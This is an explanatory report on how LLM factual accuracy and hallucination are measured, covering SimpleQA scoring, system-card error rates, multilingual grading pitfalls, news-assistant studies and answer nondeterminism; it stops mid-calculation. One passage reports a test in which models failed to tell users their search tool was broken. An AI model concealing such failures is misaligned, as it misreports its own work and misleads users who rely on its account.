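OpenAI had already published a test that counts abstentions separately. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question has a single answer that should not change over time. One person wrote the question and answer, a second answered it independently, and the team kept it only if the two agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of the questions, and the results suggested that about 3% of the set has faults, such as ambiguous questions or conflicting sources.

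SimpleQA's questions are hard by design. Writers could keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, usually versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A model's score therefore doesn't measure how often it gets everyday questions wrong. The selection may also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, although Anthropic's Claude models did not do especially well either.

A language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues checked 300 of its grades by hand and disagreed with two. The first three columns of figures below show their results in per cent. The last column applies a penalty of 1 by subtracting the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones.

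| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Score with penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | −13.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | −81.9 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | −55.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | −13.6 |
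| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | −14.5 |

GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini answered similarly few questions correctly, but o1-mini gave far fewer false answers because it declined to answer more than a quarter of the questions. GPT-4o scored nine points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on correct answers, but fifteen points lower once wrong answers were penalized. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, Claude 3 Sonnet would rank first among the eight models, despite getting only 5.7% of the questions right. At either penalty, a program that always printed "I don't know" would score zero and beat all eight.

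Wei and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This score still rewards a good deal of guessing. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, its F-score is 2C / (N + A). Attempting one more question, with probability c of getting it right, adds 1 to A and, on average, c to C. That raises the F-score whenever c is greater than C / (N + A), which is half the current F-score. GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have improved its score on average. The threshold cannot exceed 50%, however harmful mistakes are. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which Kalai pointed out to them, and suggest penalizing wrong answers instead.

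A confidence threshold is useful only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. When the researchers asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, answers given with higher confidence were more often correct, but every model overstated its confidence. A user who tells such a model to answer only when it is 90% sure should therefore expect more than one in ten of its answers to be wrong.

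SimpleQA does not show whether a model that does well on short answers also gets its facts right in long ones. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* checks this with a simple test that others could copy. The researchers ask a model five short questions one at a time, then all five in a single query, and compare the answers.

### Error rates from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

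Published hallucination rates for recent models range from under 1% to over 80%, and much of that spread comes from testers using different denominators. OpenAI usually reports either the share of claims that are false or the share of responses that contain at least one error. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis reports wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not answer correctly. Tests also differ in their questions and in whether the model can search the web.

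OpenAI publishes its figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports errors measured on prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with search switched on.

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, quick answers | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
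| GPT-5, with reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The reasoning version of GPT-5 made false claims at about a third the rate of o3, the previous reasoning model. A model can reduce its errors by saying less, so it is also worth checking the number of correct claims per response in any such table (here, the last column). The quick version of GPT-5 made about one fewer correct claim per response than GPT-4o.

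OpenAI used three public tests to measure how often GPT-5 with reasoning made false claims in long answers. Search lowered the rate modestly on the two parts of LongFact, from 1.1% to 0.7% and from 1.4% to 0.8%, and much more on FActScore, from 3.7% to 1.0%.

Progress has not been steady. Candid.Technology reported that o3 hallucinated 33% of the time in one of OpenAI's earlier tests, twice as often as o1, though it was also more accurate. It made more claims overall, both true and false. In the comparison OpenAI published with GPT-5.2, 7.3% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses contained a major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, according to Aigazine. GPT-5's rate there is also higher than the 4.8% in its own system card, so the two sets of figures should not be combined into one trend.

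OpenAI announced a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the figures had changed to 2% and 9.4% on launch day, then back again by the next evening. OpenAI said the changes to scores in its announcement came from ordinary variation between test runs and from corrections. Astra's rate is well below its predecessor's in both versions. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card gave barely any details of the test and omitted even the number of questions. Without that number, outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval for the 4.2% rate.

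OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another test, which uses conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It checks whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at very low reasoning settings. That is encouraging for ordinary users, since most conversations run at low settings. However, the test tends to favor any newer model, because the conversations were selected for an older model's errors and are less likely to bring out the newer model's own typical errors.

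The same card includes a test of whether the model admits a limitation. OpenAI gave the models tasks that normally need a web search, but with a broken search tool, and counted how often the final message didn't mention that the tool was broken. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra.

Independent results from 2026 look much less favorable, partly because the questions are harder and the models answer from memory. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its AA-Omniscience test in November 2025 to remove the reward for guessing. Wrong answers carry a penalty of 1, and overall scores range from −100 to 100. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that only four of the 40 models tested at launch scored above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 13.

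Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 later topped the accuracy ranking with 57%. Its hallucination rate was 86%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 86% of the 43% of questions it did not get right, or about 37% of all questions. It gave a partial answer or none to only 6% of all questions.

GPT-6 Astra did better, leading a later version of the ranking with a net score of 44. Artificial Analysis did not list it among the three most accurate entries, the lowest of which had 65%, so its accuracy was at most 65% and it answered at most about 21% of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, and no OpenAI model is in the top three on the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In this table, the leader on net score and the leader on accuracy show the effect of the penalty for wrong answers. The shares of wrong and missing answers are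 calculated from the published scores, with rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | About 69% |

Fable 5.1 would beat Carbon by nine points on a test that counted only right answers, but Carbon wins here because it declines most of the questions it can't answer. A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model that can answer very few questions can still achieve one by declining nearly all the others. On the earlier version of the ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%.

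Contamination does not seem to distort these scores much. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

There is less evidence on GPT-6.2. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese report published within hours of the launch, describes developers who found the new models unstable and more prone to hallucinate, despite strong official scores. These first impressions are weak evidence of how often the models hallucinate, but they are a reason not to assume that the newest model is the most truthful.

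### Which findings from 2023 still hold

The accuracy figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are out of date. The newer GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly in 2024, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 70.2% on Google's revised version of the test, as *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports. Newer models also don't all share GPT-4's poor performance on unanswerable questions. Astra, for example, is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to admit that its search tool is broken.

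However, a model that knows more is still not necessarily better at admitting what it doesn't know. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.1 each led on accuracy but gave wrong answers far more often than they declined to answer, much as GPT-4 did in 2023. Anyone choosing a model still needs to look at both its accuracy and how often it answers wrongly instead of declining.

Performance also still varies enough by subject that Artificial Analysis recommends choosing a model for its intended use rather than its overall score. It is less clear whether law is still a weak point for ChatGPT. According to Claimer's *Public evidence library*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance. The figure combines all three fields, so it doesn't show the change for law alone, and the remaining error rate could still be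 high.

The finding about unanswerable questions is the hardest to update. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience use questions that have answers, and measure whether a model declines those it can't answer correctly. Most of Shen and colleagues' unanswerable questions instead tested whether the model could detect that a passage didn't contain the answer. A company that wants a chat model to answer from its own documents needs to know whether the model can do this, but neither benchmark measures it. The company would have to write some unanswerable questions about its documents, mix them with answerable ones, and count how often the model gets each kind wrong.

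## Testing the same questions in other languages

Nearly all the scores so far come from questions in English, and they are a poor guide to how well a model answers in Hindi or Russian. Anyone who runs the same test in those languages has to make choices that can change the score by 20 points or more.

### Choices in a multilingual test

The simplest approach is to translate an existing test, so that no language gets a harder set of questions. XQuAD has 1,190 English questions about short passages, with translations into ten other languages. But a translation error can make a question unanswerable, and some questions depend on knowledge that is less common in other countries. Even if translated perfectly into Turkish, the question about tweed, whose answer was the American brand Eddie Bauer, would puzzle many people in Turkey.

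Questions written locally are closer to what people in a country ask, but their scores are hard to compare across languages. If a model correctly answers 90% of questions about Canadian news in English and 80% of questions about Turkish news in Turkish, the tester can't tell whether the language or the news was harder.

The tester also has to pick a language for the instructions. The passage and question might be in Hindi while the sentence telling the model what to do with them is in English. An ordinary user would normally write everything in Hindi, but a programmer building a Hindi app might well leave the instructions in English.

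The scoring program can also lower results in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. The standard program for SQuAD, which testers also use for XQuAD, splits text into words at the spaces before it calculates F1. If the reference answer is "Beijing" and the model replies "Beijing City", the English reply gets an F1 of 67%, because one of its two words matches. In Chinese, the program treats 北京 and 北京市 as two different words and gives the reply zero.

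F1 scoring relies on spaces between words, which Chinese doesn't use, and this probably distorted the results of a large study, *ChatGPT Beyond English* (Lai, Ngo and colleagues, 2023). The study gave ChatGPT the XQuAD questions with English instructions. By F1, ChatGPT scored 65.8% in Spanish and 42.3% in Chinese, a difference of 23.5 points. By exact match, which doesn't depend on spaces, it scored 41.8% and 37.1%, a difference of 4.7 points. A reader who saw only the F1 scores would conclude that ChatGPT was far worse at reading Chinese than Spanish.

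### ChatGPT and GPT-4 in 13 languages

Tan and colleagues, whose program graded about 190,000 answers, also broke down some of their results by language. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Language | Questions | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 558 | 66.49 | 66.09 |
| Dutch | 535 | 65.05 | 69.72 |
| German | 558 | 62.54 | 73.91 |
| French | 558 | 62.19 | 62.00 |
| Spanish | 535 | 61.87 | 57.69 |
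| Romanian | 534 | 59.55 | 63.41 |
| Italian | 558 | 58.96 | 73.91 |
| Portuguese | 549 | 52.64 | 52.25 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 26 | 50.00 | 66.67 |
| Chinese | 768 | 33.46 | 44.62 |
| Russian | 549 | 32.24 | 49.58 |
| Persian | 531 | 22.03 | 31.71 |
| Hindi | 554 | 21.48 | 25.00 |

The numbers of questions are inferred from the scores, not taken from the paper's own table. If the models answered 558 English questions, ChatGPT's 66.49% corresponds to 371 right answers, and the scores of the other four models, excluding GPT-4, also give whole numbers. The same arithmetic works for every other language.

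The questions in the twelve languages other than Chinese add up to 6,045, exactly the number that Tan and colleagues took from the dataset QALD-9. The Chinese questions therefore almost certainly came from MKQA, their other multilingual dataset, so the 33-point gap between English and Chinese compares two different sets of questions. ChatGPT scored 44% on MKQA as a whole, about 11 points higher than its score in Chinese.

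Tan and colleagues read too much into GPT-4's failure to beat ChatGPT in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese when they suggest it may be a sign of slowing progress in languages. In three of the four languages the difference is less than half a point. Most of GPT-4's scores also don't fit the numbers of questions in the table, so it probably answered a different set, possibly a much smaller one. Its scores in German and Italian are identical and match 17 right answers out of 23. If 23 is the real number, the 95% interval for GPT-4's German score runs from about 54% to 87%, with ChatGPT's 62.54% well inside it.

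### How much of the gap comes from the grader

ChatGPT scored at least 50% in all nine languages written in the Latin alphabet and no more than about 33% in the four written in other scripts. A shortage of training text doesn't explain such a clean split. Lai and colleagues report that Russian makes up 6.0% of Common Crawl, the web archive that supplied most of GPT-3's training text, and German makes up 5.9%. Yet ChatGPT scored 30 points lower in Russian than in German on almost the same questions.

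The grading program matched phrases in the reply against lists of names, so it could mark correct Russian answers wrong. Russian names change their endings with their role in the sentence, and foreign names often have more than one accepted Russian spelling. The program also accepted close matches, which would have let it count some of these answers as correct, but not for numbers, dates or yes/no questions. It could easily have marked a correct year wrong if a Persian reply gave it in Persian digits.

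The grader could have rejected half of the correct answers in Russian, Hindi, Persian and Chinese and still had an overall error rate of only 2.71%. Of the 3,000 questions that Tan and colleagues checked by hand, only about 40 would have been in those languages.

Grading errors could explain the whole gap between German and Russian only if the grader had wrongly rejected nearly half of ChatGPT's correct Russian answers. For Hindi, the share would have to be about two-thirds.

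Tests in which the model only picks from a list provide a check, because grading them doesn't require matching names. Lai and colleagues gave ChatGPT two such tests in spring 2023. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. X-CSQA is a translated version of the everyday-knowledge test CommonsenseQA. With English instructions, ChatGPT scored 64.5% in German and 60.8% in Russian on XNLI, and 52.6% in German and 50.2% in Russian on X-CSQA. Its Chinese scores were within about six points of its German scores on both tests. Its Hindi scores were 16 points below its German scores on XNLI and 12 points below on X-CSQA.

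Choosing an answer is easier than recalling a name, so these multiple-choice tests may miss a real weakness in Russian. Still, the grader probably explains much of the Russian shortfall. The grader and the change of dataset probably each explain some of the Chinese shortfall, but ChatGPT really was worse in Hindi.

A result from the older models supports the same conclusion. The second version of GPT-3.5 beat the third by 6 to 10 points in Russian, Hindi and Persian, but trailed it in all the other languages. OpenAI is unlikely to have removed that much knowledge of Russian between versions. It seems more likely that the model's phrasing changed, which affected how often the grader recognised a correct reply.

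A tester can settle the matter by having a native speaker grade about a hundred replies in each language. Comparing those grades with the original grader's gives the original grader's error rates, which have to be measured separately for each language. The tester can then correct the scores with the same formula used when a language model acts as judge.

### Instructions in English or in the tested language

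Lai and colleagues tested ChatGPT on seven language tasks in 37 languages, though no single task covered all of them. They gave it no worked examples and started a new conversation for each question. For most tasks, they tried both English instructions and instructions translated into the language of the question with Google Translate. In the table, the percentage score before each slash is for English instructions and the one after it is for translated instructions.

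| Language | XQuAD (exact match) | XNLI | X-CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 70.2 | 75.0 |
| German | 45.9 / 44.7 | 64.5 / 51.1 | 52.6 / 61.0 |
| Spanish | 41.8 / 40.5 | 65.8 / 47.4 | 53.3 / 62.5 |
| Russian | 30.2 / 22.4 | 60.8 / 45.4 | 50.2 / 53.5 |
| Vietnamese | 36.1 / 26.8 | 55.4 / 44.8 | 42.3 / 47.9 |
| Chinese | 37.1 / 20.5 | 58.2 / 35.5 | 50.2 / 42.5 |
| Arabic | 32.0 / 24.1 | 55.3 / 22.3 | 49.4 / 47.3 |
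| Hindi | 17.5 / 0.6 | 48.8 / 5.6 | 41.1 / 38.6 |

English instructions gave better results on XQuAD and XNLI in every language. Lai and colleagues think these instructions may bring the model's internal representation of the text closer to English, which dominates its training data and which it processes best.

Some of the scores are too low to be explained by poor understanding of the language alone. XNLI has three possible answers, so random guessing would get about a third right, but ChatGPT got only 5.6% with Hindi instructions. Most of its replies were probably in a form that the scoring program couldn't match to any of the three labels. The 0.6% on XQuAD looks like a similar failure, because the F1 score for the same replies was 22.9%. One possible cause is that Hindi sentences end with a vertical bar instead of a full stop. If the researchers' clean-up removed only full stops, a correct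 one-word answer with the bar attached would count as wrong.

The F1 scores also weaken the case for using English instructions with questions in other languages. In Russian, Spanish and Vietnamese, F1 was about three points higher with translated instructions, even though exact match was lower. This may be because ChatGPT wrote longer answers when the instructions were in those languages.

On X-CSQA, by contrast, ChatGPT scored higher in most European languages when the instructions were in the same language as the questions. Its score rose from 50.5% to 61.7% in French and from 35.2% to 51.1% in Polish. It also rose by 11 points in Swahili, which makes up less than 0.01% of Common Crawl. Scores fell in Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Urdu.

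ChatGPT again did better with English instructions on a set of about 62,000 fill-in-the-blank questions in eleven Indian languages. It averaged 34.1% with English instructions and 26.1% with translated ones. Gujarati was an exception, where its score rose from 15.2% to 25.8% when the instructions were in Gujarati. IndicBERT, a small model trained for the task, scored 70.8% in Gujarati.

Other researchers had found that ChatGPT did as well or better with instructions in the language of the task. Lai and colleagues suspect that the studies used different versions of the model. A general rule about which language to use for instructions probably won't hold when the model changes, so a tester should try both English and the language of the task and report both scores. Someone who tests on behalf of ordinary users should give more weight to the score with everything in the users' own language.

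### Understanding a language and writing it

A model may be able to read a language but not write it well. Bang and colleagues tested this by having the December 2022 version of ChatGPT translate 30 sentences in each direction between English and six other languages. Native speakers counted the correct translations.

| Language | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
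| Indonesian | 28 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Chinese | 24 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Korean | 22 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Sundanese | 9 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Javanese | 7 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

Thirty sentences are too few to rank the languages precisely, but ChatGPT was clearly better at translating into English than from it. For the first four languages together, it got 86% of the translations into English right and 58% of those from English. It translated none of the sentences into Sundanese correctly, although tens of millions of people in Indonesia speak the language. Even allowing for chance, its true success rate was probably below about 11%. In Javanese and Sundanese it mistranslated words and sometimes added objects that weren't in the original. It also sometimes wrote in a related language instead of the one requested.

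The team also asked ChatGPT to judge the sentiment of short texts, such as positive or negative. It was right 84% of the time in English, 80% in Indonesian, 78% in Javanese and 56% in Buginese, a language of Indonesia with very little text online. When asked which language the Javanese texts were in, it never answered correctly.

ChatGPT did almost as well in Javanese as in English on a test where it chose a label, but it was nearly useless when it had to translate. Like the label test, multiple-choice tests don't measure how well it writes in a language. They are popular for comparing languages because they are easy to translate and grade, but a user who asks a question in Javanese presumably wants the answer in Javanese. A test for such users needs free-form answers and people who can read them.

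### News questions in 2025 and 2026

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters), examines how chat products answer questions about the news. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

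Each question went into a new chat, with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test. 271 journalists graded the 2,709 responses without being told which assistant had written them. They marked an inaccuracy, for example, as a significant issue if it could materially mislead the reader.

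They found at least one significant issue in 45% of all responses and in 36% of ChatGPT's. Gemini did far worse than the others, at 76%. The most common fault in ChatGPT's 678 responses was sourcing, with significant issues in 24%. These include claims that the cited page doesn't support and responses with no links. Significant factual errors appeared in 135 responses (20%), and 68 (10%) left out context that the reader needed. In 61 of the 135, ChatGPT misreported the broadcaster's own journalism while citing it. When asked in Swedish on 28 May who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died more than a month earlier.

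The share of responses with a significant issue varied widely between broadcasters, from 26% to 67%. Each broadcaster graded only about 120 responses, but chance alone would rarely produce such a spread. The EBU warns against attributing the differences to language, since the study was not designed to compare languages.

Results differed even between two broadcasters that tested in English. The BBC found significant issues in 37% of its responses, which included answers to some extra questions of its own. Germany's international broadcaster, DW, found notable flaws in 53%, according to its *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Language can't explain that 16-point difference. One group of journalists may have been stricter, or the assistants may have found one broadcaster's pages more easily than the other's.

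Responses in English were significantly more likely than those in other languages to include at least one direct source. This measure needed no human judgement, because a program can detect whether a response contains a web link. Georgia's public broadcaster also complained that the assistants mostly relied on English-language summaries, even when it asked them in Georgian to use its site.

These figures describe GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers. DW reported that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures the following July. It also cited a survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier.

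*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 2,100 questions to six chatbots, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, over two weeks in February 2026. The researchers wrote the questions from each day's stories on six BBC services: US and Canada, Arabic, Afrique (in French), Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The best chatbots correctly answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about events only hours old. When they had to answer in their own words, their accuracy fell by 11 to 13%. The average drop across all six was 16 to 17%.

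Across all the languages, more than 70% of the errors came from failures to retrieve the right information rather than from faulty reasoning. This fits the Georgian complaint. For current events, the quality of an answer in Hindi may depend more on what the search tool finds in Hindi than on how well the model handles the language. A test through the API with search switched off would not measure this. Models that got 88 to 96% of well-formed questions right also fell to between 19 and 70% when a question contained a subtle false premise.

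Because each service reports different stories, a gap between Hindi and Russian scores would reflect differences in the news as well as the language. Neither news study includes a language with as little online text as Javanese or Sundanese, so they don't show whether the worst results from 2022 still hold.

### Whether the answer changes with the language

A Swiss company might care less about average accuracy than about whether its German-speaking and French-speaking customers get the same answer. Accuracy alone can't show this, because a model that gets 60% of the questions right in each language might get anywhere from 20% to 60% of them right in both.

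Unequal scores in two languages limit how often the answers can agree. ChatGPT got 66% of the QALD-9 questions right in English and 32% of nearly the same questions right in Russian. If the grades are correct, it answered at least 34% of the questions correctly in English and wrongly in Russian, so its answers can have agreed on at most about two-thirds of them. If the grader wrongly rejected many Russian answers, the true agreement could be much higher.

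In the EBU study, Radio-Canada asked ChatGPT in French whether Trump was starting a trade war, and ChatGPT replied that he had started one aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity the same question in Dutch, it named the European Union as the main target. The report presents this as different "facts" for different users, but the change of language may have played no part, because the questions went to different products with requests to use different broadcasters' reporting.

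A fair test would keep the model and settings the same and change only the language. It would also need several repeats in each language, because a model can give different answers to the same question even in English alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names Canada as the main target 80% of the time and the European Union 20% of the time, whatever the language. Two English answers will then agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), and so will an English answer and a French one. A tester who asked once in each language would find disagreement about a third of the time and could easily attribute it to the change of language. Only agreement clearly below 68% would be evidence that the language had changed the answer.

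## Asking the same question many times

Before comparing answers in two languages, or from two models, testers need to know how often one model gives different answers to the same question. They measure this by sending an identical prompt several times, each time in a new conversation.

### Why identical prompts get different answers

ChatGPT's answers vary at its default temperature of 1 because the model chooses words partly at random. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that output should in theory be fully repeatable at a temperature of zero. However, hosted models still give different answers at that setting.

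The variation starts with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the first sum is rounded back to 10²⁰. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model computes its score for each possible token by adding many numbers, so a different order can change the score slightly.

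In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, published a blog post arguing that the order varies because batch sizes vary. Willison (2025) quotes its main finding, that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies". A server handles prompts from many users together, in a batch, and the chip's software splits up the sums differently for batches of different sizes. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different scores in a batch of ten and a batch of eleven. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which the tester can't see or control. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the parallel parts of a chip finish their work at unpredictable times.

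These rounding differences rarely matter when one token is far more likely than the others. When two are almost tied, rounding can decide which ranks first, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different word. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, ran 350 prompts through a small Llama model, first one at a time and then in batches of varying size. The paired answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, after which most quickly diverged.

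Longer answers are more likely to differ between runs because each token is another chance for the text to change. Suppose, for illustration, that each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of differing from the previous run. A 20-token answer would then be identical 98% of the time, but 2,000 tokens of reasoning would be identical only 14% of the time. The final answer may still be the same, since different reasoning can lead to the same result.

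Providers can prevent the variation by fixing the order of the sums, but this slows the model down. According to a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. With the order fixed, it got one answer, but a task that had taken 26 seconds took 42. Gond and colleagues measured a larger slowdown in another system, where the server's total output fell by 56% when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. They propose checking only the answers that must be repeatable and redoing them where necessary.

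OpenAI doesn't promise identical answers to the same question. Its API accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, but OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes the results as only "(mostly) deterministic". OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* says answers can still differ when every setting matches. The API also returns a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI reconfigures its servers. Testers should save it with each answer where it is available, since a change in the code could explain a sudden shift in results.

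Testers can't always lower the temperature on newer models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature setting only when reasoning is off, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano always reject it. When testers can't set the temperature, they can find out how much the answers vary only by repeating the questions.

### Ten runs at temperature zero

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much models' answers still vary when testers try to remove the variation. They gave five models eight multiple-choice tests, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The table shows some of their results, in per cent, for two OpenAI models given worked examples in the prompt.

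| Test | Model | Median accuracy | Right at least once | Right every time | Same answer every time | Same text every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | GPT-3.5 | 81.6 | 88.8 | 75.2 | 84.4 | 34.8 |
| Logical deduction | GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 36.8 |
| Professional accounting | GPT-3.5 | 50.9 | 52.5 | 48.9 | 91.1 | 76.6 |
| Professional accounting | GPT-4o | 74.5 | 89.0 | 57.8 | 66.7 | 4.6 |
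| College mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 38.0 | 39.0 | 34.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| College mathematics | GPT-4o | 69.0 | 88.0 | 44.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o was far more accurate than GPT-3.5 in college mathematics but much less consistent. It gave the same answer all ten times to only half of the questions, and never wrote exactly the same text ten times. One likely reason is that it wrote longer answers. Atil and colleagues found that, across the models, longer answers were associated with less consistency.

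The paper reports a gap of up to 70% between "best possible" and "worst possible" accuracy. Best possible accuracy counts a question as correct if any of the ten runs got it right, while worst possible accuracy (the all-correct rate) counts it only if all ten did. No single run had either score. The overall scores of actual runs differed by up to 15%, which is still a lot for a test that is supposed to be repeatable.

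Some of the variation may come from the program that extracted the answers, since Atil and colleagues warn that it relied on many hard-coded rules. But when they ran the smaller Llama model on their own machines, without the usual techniques for speeding it up, it gave the same output every time. This result fits the explanation Thinking Machines Lab published a year later.

In *AI Skill Check*, Nazario, Tan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, four times each, varying the computer and the time. They concluded that it was more consistent in language than in mathematics because its total scores varied less, with an average standard deviation of 3.6 against 6.6. Total scores are a weak basis for that conclusion, since they can stay steady while individual answers change, and in one of the four rounds of testing the language scores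 varied more. Their counts of how often the model got each question right are more informative. On one mathematics question, for example, it answered C, B, A and B when told to give only the answer, but chose the correct answer, D, all four times when it could show its working.

### 719 business hypotheses, ten times each

Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025), in *Unstable Intelligence*, ran a larger test of ChatGPT's consistency. They took 719 hypotheses from 127 open-access articles published since 2021 in marketing and management journals. A typical hypothesis predicts that one thing affects another, such as that a kind of advertisement makes people more likely to buy. The researchers asked ChatGPT whether each hypothesis was true or false and compared its answer with the article's finding. They sent each prompt ten times, to GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and to GPT-5 mini in 2025.

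| | GPT-3.5, 2024 | GPT-5 mini, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.5% | 80% |
| Right all ten times | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Wrong all ten times | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Same answer all ten times | 80.2% | 86.8% |
| Some right and some wrong | 19.8% | 13.2% |

On a true-or-false question, a model that is wrong ten times has also given the same answer ten times. The same-answer rate is therefore the sum of the second and third rows, and it matches the figures that Cicek and colleagues give for consistency. (On a multiple-choice test, the sum could be too high, because a model can be wrong in several different ways.)

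ChatGPT gave the same answer every time for 87% of the hypotheses, including 73% where it was always right and 14% where it was always wrong. Its answers changed on the remaining 13%. Washington State University's press release, *AI gets a D*, used the 73% figure as evidence that ChatGPT was inconsistent, so a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that its answers changed on the other 27%.

The errors also cluster on particular hypotheses, so asking again would have exposed few of them. Of the 719 hypotheses, 524 got ten right answers and about 100 got ten wrong ones. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being right, only 11% (0.8^10) of the hypotheses would have gotten ten right answers, and practically none would have gotten ten wrong ones.

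The overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because of the base rate. Cicek and colleagues adjusted the 80% for guessing and got an "effective accuracy" of about 60%, which they attribute to Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance. Its formula is:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed accuracy and pₑ is the accuracy expected by chance. With pₑ at 50%, the result is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. The press release reported this as "60% better than random chance" for both years, although the same calculation gives 53% for 2024. More seriously, pₑ is 50% only if about half of the hypotheses were supported or the model answered "true" about half the time.

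Neither was the case. ChatGPT was right on only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses in 2025, so it answered "true" to the other 83.6%. The calculations that follow use the published percentages but do not appear in the paper. Let s be the share of hypotheses that the articles supported. Even if ChatGPT got every one of those right, its accuracy would be:

0.80 = s + 0.164 × (1 − s)

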